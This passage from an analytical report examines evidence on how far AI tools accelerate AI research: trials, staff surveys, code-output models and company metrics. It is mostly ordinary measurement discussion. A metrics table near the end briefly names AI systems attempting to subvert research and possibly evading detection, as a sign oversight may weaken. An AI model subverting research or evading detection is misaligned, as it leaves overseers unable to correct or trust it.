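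Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the finished ones make manual work look faster than it is. Developers who used agents often did something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If they counted the whole wait, their reported times would hide time that AI saved them. Some developers also reported differences in code quality, tests or documentation, so the work done with and without AI may not have been equivalent.

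METR concluded that the figures were probably a lower bound on how much AI had helped. It judged that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR was fairly confident about the direction of the effect, reporting that the data suggested "material acceleration" from newer models.

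At least one error could instead exaggerate the benefit of AI. Becker and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The trial would then show a growing speedup because manual work had become slower, even if nobody was getting more done than before.

### How much the effect varies

In the early-2025 trial, AI slowed down about three quarters of the developers and sped up the others, a difference that the average hides. METR published the data from both trials, and an outside reanalysis looked for similar variation in the August data. The reanalysis found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for other tasks. For the developer who seemed to gain most, it was 25%. The reanalysis gives no uncertainty intervals for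 these figures, and the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the contrast larger.

The same reanalysis tried to adjust for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimate to about a 20% reduction in time. If that assumption is right, selection hid a moderate benefit, far smaller than the threefold speedup that METR's survey respondents reported. But a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two may be unlike anything the developers submitted, and reweighting the submitted tasks cannot show how common such tasks were.

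The interval of +2% to +39% accounts for chance within the early-2025 trial, but a repeat with other developers, projects and tools might have a different true effect. The size of that variation can't be estimated from one trial, so a second reanalysis estimated it from collections of medical and economic trials. It put the probability that AI slowed developers down on average, across trials of this kind, at between 72% and 79%. One version based on economic trials gave an interval for the average effect from 55% less time to 193% more. The slowdown among these 16 developers was therefore weak evidence about developers in general, even in the spring of 2025.

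### Trials on research tasks

The developers in METR's two trials worked on open-source software. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to AI research.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, timed people as they tried to reproduce a published result from a paper's code and data. The 20 papers came from machine learning and the social sciences. Five of the authors took part, and none attempted a paper they had seen while selecting papers for the study. Each person attempted five papers with an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and five without AI. At least one person attempted each paper in each condition.

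Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because 5 of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, a person started the agent and it then did all the work. If that person could have done something else while the agent worked, AI reduced the demand on human attention by more than it reduced session time.

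This is still a favourable case for AI. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% in most of its runs on a benchmark of similar tasks, and an agent can complete few stages of real research alone this often. The participants also ran the study, and they had no independent way to check the reproduced results. The trial does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark while sessions become only about twice as fast.

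METR's redesign, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In the pilot, everyone tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold the tasks that suited AI best.

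The 1.8-fold speedup comes on top of whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave. If people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast at this task as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would be 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. The pilot didn't measure how much Opus 4.6 itself sped people up. But METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results to track how quickly AI's help was growing, even without knowing the starting point. That growth may matter more for an early warning than the total speedup.

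One task is a narrow basis for such a series, and this one has a clear score. Benchmarks overstate AI's abilities on this kind of work. As in TasteVal, a slightly better final result can also count as many hours saved. The time limit covered only active human work, so the speedup leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, which can delay a real project.

### The shrinking control group

In a trial that compares AI with no AI, working without AI means giving up more as AI improves. Suppose that in the ten-task example a better model can also do tasks 6 and 7 in an hour each. The true saving rises from 20% to 32.5%. But the developer now keeps five tasks out of the trial, and the five that remain take 10% longer with AI, compared with 4% longer in the earlier trial. The trial would show a larger slowdown even though AI had become more useful, so the improvement itself could keep an alarm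 based on the trial from going off.

Most of the remedies METR has considered solve only part of the problem. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials could persuade more people to follow the rules, but the cost rises as working without AI becomes more of a sacrifice. METR could also randomise by person instead of by task. Participants would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but half of them would have to give up AI completely, so fewer would join. Differences between people would also make the result noisier.

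Control groups are easier to find where people don't yet depend on AI, because people who lack a tool can serve as controls without giving anything up. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code, its coding agent. Few people at AI companies could serve as controls in this way, because staff there already use these tools every day.

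METR (2026) also estimated time savings without a control group. A language model estimated how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, produced by seven METR technical staff in January 2026, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. These estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. This method is much cheaper than a trial, but the times without AI are a model's estimates rather than measurements. The transcripts also cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, some of which they might never have done by hand.

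People who turn down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI must value it, but a shortage of volunteers may partly reflect comfort rather than speed. After the early-2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed most of them down. Some said that the work took less effort with AI.

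## What researchers and engineers report about themselves

People who won't give up AI for a trial can still take a survey in which they compare the work they did with the work they would have done without AI. The survey takes minutes and needs no control group, but its accuracy is limited by how well people can imagine their job without tools they use every day.

### METR's survey of early 2026

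METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years but had used AI for programming for 19 months and coding agents for seven months.

To measure speed, METR asked respondents how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was 3 times as long. Three other questions were about value, which METR defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For the months question, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. For the copies question, they estimated how many people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. For the fraction question, they estimated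 how much of the value they would still have produced without AI.

The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR meant the months and fraction questions to agree. For example, someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half the value in one month. But the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected higher answers to the copies question, because several people have to divide up a job and coordinate, but found no clear sign of this.

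METR has no firm explanation for the differences, but rounding could account for much of them. A respondent who would have produced 50% of the value without AI has an uplift of 2, and one who would have produced 70% has an uplift of about 1.4, so a modest change in a rough percentage covers the whole range of medians. Respondents also disagreed about which version was the most intuitive, although the results were similar when METR used each person's preferred one. The range of 1.4 to 2 therefore shows how much the wording matters, and the true uplift could lie outside it.

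The gap between the speed and value answers was smaller than METR had expected.

For one of the value questions, METR also asked about the year before and the year after. The median estimate of uplift was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents gave all three answers in one sitting, so the 2025 figure reflects how they remembered that year rather than what they would have said at the time. It is close to the forecasts of developers in METR's early-2025 trial, who expected AI to make them about 1.32 times as fast. But AI slowed those developers down, so the agreement is evidence that beliefs have been consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate.

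### Checks and weaknesses

METR removed 10 of the 359 responses because they had too many problems, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%, or more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind. The strictness of this filter hardly affects most of the main results, but it does affect the median for speed. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. This is only weak evidence that the answers are accurate, because people can be consistently wrong, and some may have guessed that METR would compare their answers.

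Another check was how much pay respondents would give up to keep AI tools, which should be a lot if AI really doubles the value of their work. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence too. A Claude model had estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire pay. Employees' answers are also a poor measure of the value of their extra output, since most of the benefit goes to their employer.

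The sample is a bigger problem. METR found its respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. This is a convenience sample, made up of people METR could easily reach rather than people drawn at random from a defined population. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so a small difference in willingness to reply can change the result. If one recipient in five is an AI enthusiast, and enthusiasts are four times as likely to reply, they will make up half the respondents. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, which may have attracted some people less interested in the subject.

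METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overrated AI, and METR leans weakly towards this explanation. They may also have corrected too far, do work that suits AI less well, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. Staff may also have been much more likely to reply than people who got an email, so their answers would include more from those who find AI only moderately useful.

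METR also reviewed the seven respondents who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described AI doing things that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity or speed rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge. The review suggests that averages are unsafe to use, because extreme answers can pull them up. It doesn't show that the typical answer is too high, since seven answers out of 349 barely affect a median.

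### Surveys inside AI companies

Most of the published numbers from inside AI companies come from Anthropic. The sources include a survey of engineers and researchers by its Societal Impacts team, and small polls in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of each new model. Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself describes a larger poll from March 2026. The most recent number comes from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026).

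| Date and model | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Claude models in general | Engineers and researchers | Productivity up 50% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 staff | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026, Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median 4 times the output |
| August 2026, AI in general | Staff across the company | 59% say a task takes a quarter of the time or less |

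The small polls are too noisy to show a trend. The mean fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although the newer model was better. The gains reported for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and leaving out a single answer of 700% would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2.

The poll on Mythos Preview was much larger, and its median was twice as high. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, but the poll also covered a different group of people, so the improvement in the model may not explain the whole increase. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, including how long people spent on their answers.

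He also pointed out that "4 times" could mean researcher uplift, or merely that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Greenblatt wrote that if he believed researcher uplift was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI could take over coding at an AI company would fall from four years to about 1.3.

METR suspects that Anthropic's staff had the second meaning in mind. If so, their figure of 4 is comparable to the 3 that METR's respondents gave for speed, rather than the 1.4 to 2 they gave for value. If the ratio of value to speed is the same at Anthropic as in METR's survey, a speed gain of 4 corresponds to a value gain of roughly 1.9 to 2.7. The conversion is rough because researchers at an AI company may choose their extra tasks differently from academics and founders.

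Anthropic's reading of the poll is also unclear. It wrote that it took the result seriously, but that doubling overall progress would require an uplift of around 40, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimates that an uplift of about 5 would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how research works, or it doesn't believe the poll measured researcher uplift.

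The August figure covers tasks that suit AI, so it is weak evidence about the whole job. If AI lets someone do half of a 40-hour workload in a quarter of the time and doesn't affect the rest, the total falls to 25 hours, and the person is only 1.6 times as fast. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% reported savings this large, less than half the share at Anthropic. Sacher and colleagues compared two groups with very different jobs, so the gap could exist because AI suits the work at Anthropic better, or because people there are more skilled at using it or more enthusiastic about it.

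METR also used staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees in its assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Figures from other companies are scarcer. Between November 2024 and March 2025, forecasters for the scenario *AI 2027* asked five current or former frontier AI researchers by what factor AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. The answers ranged from barely above 1 to 2, with a median of 1.2. At least two of the five seemed to confuse progress as a whole with researchers' productivity, which would make their answers too high.

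### Why people misjudge work without AI

Surveys have generally reported larger gains from AI than experiments have. Part of the difference may be that most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later. METR knows of only one study that compared people's own estimates with their measured results, its early 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI.

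One source of error is that people know how long a task took with AI but have to guess how long it would have taken without it. The guess gets harder the longer it has been since they worked without AI. Recent experience may not correct the error, though. The developers in the trial did almost half their tasks without AI, in the same weeks and on the same projects, and still misjudged the difference AI made.

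Even an accurate estimate of time saved is misleading when people shift towards tasks that AI has made quicker. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and said that 27% of this assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Suppose that all the assisted work would have taken three times as long by hand. In 100 hours, someone then does 40 hours of work without Claude and 60 hours with it, which would have taken 40 + 180 = 220 hours by hand, a gain of 2.2 times. But about 16 of the 60 assisted hours went on extra tasks. If those were worthless, the remaining work would have taken about 171 hours by hand, and the gain is 1.7 times. The extra tasks were presumably worth something, so the true gain in this example is between 1.7 and 2.2 times.

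The same problem affects estimates that don't rely on people's memories. METR's analysis of Claude Code transcripts treats the time savings it found as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. The savings may also have been higher for people who ran several agents at once.

Enjoyment can distort the estimate too, since it is easy to mistake a more pleasant afternoon for a shorter one.

Social pressure and money could also affect the answers, although none of these surveys measured their influence. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* that Anthropic also found that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. An employee in that position has a reason to say the tools are working. Staff at AI companies often own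 shares in their employer, and founders have investors to impress. Respondents at startups reported larger gains in METR's survey, but that may be because small companies with new codebases benefit more.

Pressure can bias answers up or down, and the direction can depend on what respondents think the survey is for. Staff may prefer a low answer if a high one could lead to burdensome safety measures. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raised this among other concerns, and criticised Anthropic for relying on its 16-person survey to rule out risk.

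### The case for surveys, and how to improve them

Despite these errors, METR wants AI companies to run more surveys. Surveys are cheap, and a company can repeat them with every new model. They can cover all of someone's work, including planning and discussion, whereas benchmarks and trials cover a selection of tasks. They also include the keenest users, whom METR's later trial missed, and can cover models that the public can't yet use. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the staff poll was, in Greenblatt's view, almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model was speeding up research.

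METR's main proposal is to ask about value, carefully defined, instead of speed. The months question does this by fixing the value of the work, so that respondents estimate only the time. Even a perfect answer would leave out any research AI contributes that no employee would count as their own, and any change AI makes to how a company organises its work.

METR also recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity for the company, how much AI tools help the employees they oversee. Their role is closer to that of someone deciding whether the tools are worth the cost, and METR expects them to give more grounded answers. A manager can compare several people and see which projects were finished. But managers who chose the tools, or told their teams to use them, have their own reasons to believe the tools work. No one has yet shown that managers' estimates are closer to measured results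 than employees' own estimates.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he cares less about an unbiased sample than about hearing from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in forecasting AI. The confusion among the researchers polled for *AI 2027* supports his view, since a large sample doesn't help if people answer different questions. But people with a strong interest in AI forecasting often already have firm views about the answer. Greenblatt would also like an outside organisation to run the surveys, so that results from different companies are comparable, and he would like Anthropic to publish the estimates of senior figures such as its co-founder Jared Kaplan.

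After reviewing Anthropic's 16-person survey, METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how long each person had used the model. It also suggested letting people give any percentage, because the lowest option for one crucial question was "less than 50%". METR would shorten its own survey, since many participants complained of fatigue.

METR would also take away some respondents' AI access for a month. Knowing this could happen gives people a reason to think about how much compensation they would want for giving up AI. Asking how much they would want for losing other tools would show whether their answers are meaningful. If someone demands as much for losing their calendar as for losing AI, the figure probably doesn't measure productivity.

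Finally, METR wants to survey the same people again. A change in the median could then no longer come from a change in who replied. The repeat survey would also test the respondents' forecasts, starting with their prediction of 2.5 for March 2027. If they report 4 for that month, either AI has improved faster than they expected or they have become more generous in judging it, and METR would need output data to tell which.

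## Adoption and output data from AI developers

AI companies log how much each employee uses AI, how much code their engineers add and how much computing power each team consumes. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover the people and models that matter most for an early warning, but none of them directly measures research progress. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing some of these figures in 2026.

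### Use, output and organisation

Usage data are the easiest to collect but the least direct measure of research progress. Median AI use in OpenAI's research department, measured by the amount of text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two reports with this title. By October, the median was $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

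Spending can rise because researchers get more done, but also because agents fail and start again, or because newer models cost more. Median spending at OpenAI roughly quadrupled in two months, and researchers' output is very unlikely to have grown as much.

The share of code that AI writes is a slightly better measure, because it counts only code that a company has accepted. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Because a share can't exceed 100%, this measure will soon stop changing, even if AI keeps becoming more useful.

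Output data count what people and their agents finish, such as merged code, completed tasks or experiments. They are a more direct measure of research progress than adoption data, but merged code may have nothing to do with research, and an experiment can be uninformative.

As AI takes over work, a company may also hire fewer researchers, spend more of its budget on compute or let agents do more without approval. These organisational changes are evidence of how far the company relies on AI, but they have many other possible causes and tend to come late.

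### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. It reached eight times the old level in the second quarter. Growth therefore slowed from a factor of 2.3 between the first two of these quarters to 1.4 between the last two. Three quarters are too few to establish a trend, but the slowdown is a reason not to extrapolate from the period of fastest growth.

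The eightfold figure is an average across active contributors, so a small group that merges very large amounts of code could account for much of the increase. An active contributor is anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average would also rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa considers this unlikely.

The count also includes lines that no one wrote by hand. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the merged code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times as much as an engineer used to merge in total, yet Kwa reports that people now write very little code by hand. The remainder is this large partly because it includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's system fails to recognise.

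### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa's estimate that eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.83 times as productive comes from a model that combines code with everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponent on code is the share of research time that went on coding before AI.

This formula, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, assumes a particular answer to how well code can replace other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general version with an adjustable elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is low, code and other work are complements, like left and right shoes, and more code is of little use without more of the rest. When it is high, they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. The result hardly changes:

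| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers have a reason to spend less time coding, because the amount of other work they do limits their progress. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time it used to take, they must code about 23 times as fast, and most of the benefit comes from the hours this frees for other work. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding and do less of everything else. Part of the eightfold increase then comes from the extra hours, so each hour of coding is only about five times as productive. The total benefit is similar in both cases because the extra code is worth less in the case where the speedup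 is larger.

The close agreement is partly a coincidence. The two effects almost cancel when code output has risen about 7.4 times, and Anthropic's figure happens to be near that. If output reached 16 times the old level, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.2 to 4.9. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling algorithmic progress takes an uplift of about 3.5, so the model would become less precise in the range where its answer matters most.

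Very low elasticities don't fit the data. Even if coding were instant, researchers could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportions, code could then only double too, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. With an elasticity of 0.3, matching that rise would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and to take up only 3.5% of researchers' time. Kwa concludes that other work isn't a strict bottleneck, provided researchers divide their time sensibly.

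The assumption that coding took half of research time affects the estimated uplift much more than the elasticity does. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2 if coding took a third of the time and 4 if it took two thirds. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

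### Is the extra code worth as much?

In Kwa's first model, every line is equally valuable. A second version separates high-stakes code from low-stakes code, and in it AI speeds up high-stakes code much less. If AI makes low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, for example, it makes high-stakes code only three times as fast (the cube root of 27). Most of the new lines are then low-stakes, and they add less value because the two kinds of code are complements. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, eight times as many lines are worth only about six times as much, and the uplift is 2.49. Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took 30% to 90% of coding time, which gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

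AI may also use more lines of code than a person would for the same function. Kwa's central estimate from METR's early-2025 trial is 1.83 times as many. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves about 4.4, and the uplift in the second model falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two, because Anthropic's output more than tripled after AI was already writing most of its code, while newer models didn't seem much wordier than earlier ones. The evidence about newer models' wordiness is anecdotal, and code could become more bloated as people merge more than they have time to read.

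Some readers of Kwa's essay guessed that AI writes 25% to 66% more lines for the same function, or up to twice as many if the count includes unnecessary tests and instruction files for agents. One reader suggested having an AI delete as many lines as it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does. If it could delete a much larger share of the AI code, the eightfold figure would need a large correction. Anthropic has both kinds of code and could run this experiment.

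Other new code serves a new purpose but is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He argues that such code can't be worthless. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a tool that would take 25 hours by hand presumably expects it to be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4% of what 25 hours of ordinary coding would produce. That minimum is so low that a large volume of this code could still add very little.

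Both this argument and the main model assume that researchers spend their time where it most helps research. But researchers may code more because it has become fun, or because company policy encourages it. Anthropic doesn't reward people for lines of code, but one reader pointed out that merged code is still a very visible sign of work. Another reader accepted Kwa's equations but questioned the direction of the inference. Kwa assumes that researchers spend their time well and infers that the extra code is valuable, but someone who doubts the code's value could equally infer from the same figures that researchers spend their time badly.

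Code can also be valuable without advancing research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers but probably did little to speed up development of the next model. One reader thought most of Anthropic's new code served commercial purposes like this.

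Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from one metric. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5 times. Under Kwa's simple formula, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 and Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for the same spring. Moderate corrections for wordiness and low-value code therefore account for most of the gap between Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates, and Anthropic could measure both.

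### How long the work would have taken by hand

Another approach is to estimate how long a person would have needed to produce the same work without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), Amy Deng did this for the Claude Code transcripts of METR staff and estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. Deng measured the time people spent by counting ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A language model estimated the time needed without AI, counting only the successful parts of each session and ignoring time spent setting up agents.

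Several errors make the savings look larger than they were. When people estimated how long 34 of the sessions would have taken without AI, the model's estimates were usually higher than theirs, though typically within a factor of two or three. The model tended to count a task as finished if the user left without complaining, and it could not detect when one session repeated another's failed work. Staff also estimated their own savings on a few days, and every estimate was below the model's. People in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so a method that gives higher figures than staff's own estimates is probably overestimating too. The method may also leave out time users spend reading Claude's code without typing, which would make the savings look larger still.

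Much of the work might never have been done without AI. One person reviewed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The person with the highest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. The additional tasks may have been less valuable.

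Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request from 41 core contributors without AI. It took the middle estimate for each pull request, divided those hours among the days the contributor had worked on it, and added up each contributor's hours for each day. The table gives the share of contributor-days with at least 12 or 24 hours of estimated work, with 90% intervals for the 24-hour share.

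| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

No one can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so long hours alone can't explain the largest totals. In the rise from 2.0% to 8.2%, the starting figure is based on only two such days in the spring of 2025. The increase since the following two quarters, when the share was about 1%, is better established. It happened mostly in early 2026, when Anthropic's code output also rose steeply.

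The exact percentages depend on the models' time estimates. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice the estimates, the share of days above 24 hours in the latest quarter would be 25%, not 8%. Epoch AI also had to infer working days from the dates when people saved their code. Someone who worked on a change all week and saved it on Friday would appear to have done the whole week's work that day.

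Even with perfect estimates, the method gives only an upper bound on the time AI saves. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours with AI on a feature that would take 32 hours by hand. The saving is 24 hours only if the engineer would have built exactly that feature without AI. If the engineer would instead have built a simpler version in ten hours, AI saved two hours and produced a somewhat better feature. The larger the estimate, the less likely that anyone would have done the same work by hand.

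### Tasks completed by OpenAI's agents

The second of OpenAI's two reports, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), appeared in November. In March, the company's agents, working without human intervention, completed 23% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%, according to The Rundown AI. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from real research tasks rather than a benchmark. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

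Better agents may not account for the whole improvement, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. This effect can be large. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, a team that went from delegating only coding to delegating 39% monitoring and 61% coding would see its overall success rate rise from 25% to 46%, even if the agents hadn't changed. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

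Anthropic publishes a figure that is less sensitive to this choice because it covers all AI research and development, not just the tasks people delegate. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. If that 26% needed no human time and AI helped with nothing else, people could do the same total work about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Time spent supervising would lower this figure, and AI help with other tasks would raise it. Claude also provides some of the ratings behind the index, so errors in those ratings could affect the trend.

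*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, noted that lines of code per contributor at OpenAI had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Experiments are closer to research progress than code is, so this is a reason to be sceptical of uplift estimates based on code alone. Grendel1209 also sees this as evidence against a large AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's.

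Fewer additional experiments don't necessarily mean slower research, because researchers may be running larger experiments or choosing them better. The number they can run also depends on compute. In September, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but warned that its compute had grown as well. If compute now limits experiments, researchers could write code much more productively without learning much faster from experiments.

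OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If that is the most they would give up, they value 60% of the team with agents as much as the whole team without them, which is equivalent to having 1.67 times as many staff. That is less valuable than making the same people 1.67 times as fast. The implied gain is therefore far below the eightfold increase in code, although it is also self-reported.

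Counts of tasks and code also don't reflect the occasional idea that matters more than months of routine work. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in interviews. For the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights, although they still complained about the agents' research judgement. A few insights like these could speed up progress noticeably while hardly changing the average success rate.

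### Time, staff, compute and permissions

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI R&D automation, seven of which come from a company's operations and organisation. The table shows what each could reveal and why it could mislead.

| Metric | What to look for | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | More time directing and checking AI | Company priorities may change, and software misses thinking away from the screen |
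| Defects in AI-generated work | More errors that get past review | Companies may define defects differently or catch human errors more easily |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | More frequent or more serious incidents | AI systems may evade detection, or may have misunderstood instructions |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | Funding and the job market also affect hiring |
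| Compute by activity | More compute for the company's own agents | Customer demand and efficiency also change the split |
| Compute's share of research spending | Compute costs growing faster than pay | Training runs may grow, or chip prices may rise |
| Permission lists | More actions that agents can take without approval | Staff may not follow the written rules |

The two metrics on errors and subversion are mainly about whether people can still oversee the research. Defect rates would also help interpret code output, because code that needs repair later is worth less. Data on researchers' time would directly improve Kwa's model. Code and other work are probably complements if Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, and probably substitutes if they spend 83%.

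Headcount is a particularly poor early signal because a company could hire more researchers as automation advances. Until AI can do the whole job, each researcher may become more valuable because one person can direct more work.

Compute allocation can also change abruptly for reasons unrelated to automation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so total use barely changed. An outsider who saw only the Astra figures might have concluded that research had slowed sharply.

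Companies have begun to report some of this information. OpenAI's November report covers how researchers spend their time, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute allocation and the oversight of agents. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation if they fear government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check the figures. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data for this purpose.

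Even accurate records may give little warning, because most of these metrics can detect automation only after it has happened. The effect on progress may also not be proportional to the amount of automation. AI could do nearly all the work at a company while one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, limits the pace. The records would then show extensive automation but little acceleration. If AI later took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

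## The overall pace of AI progress

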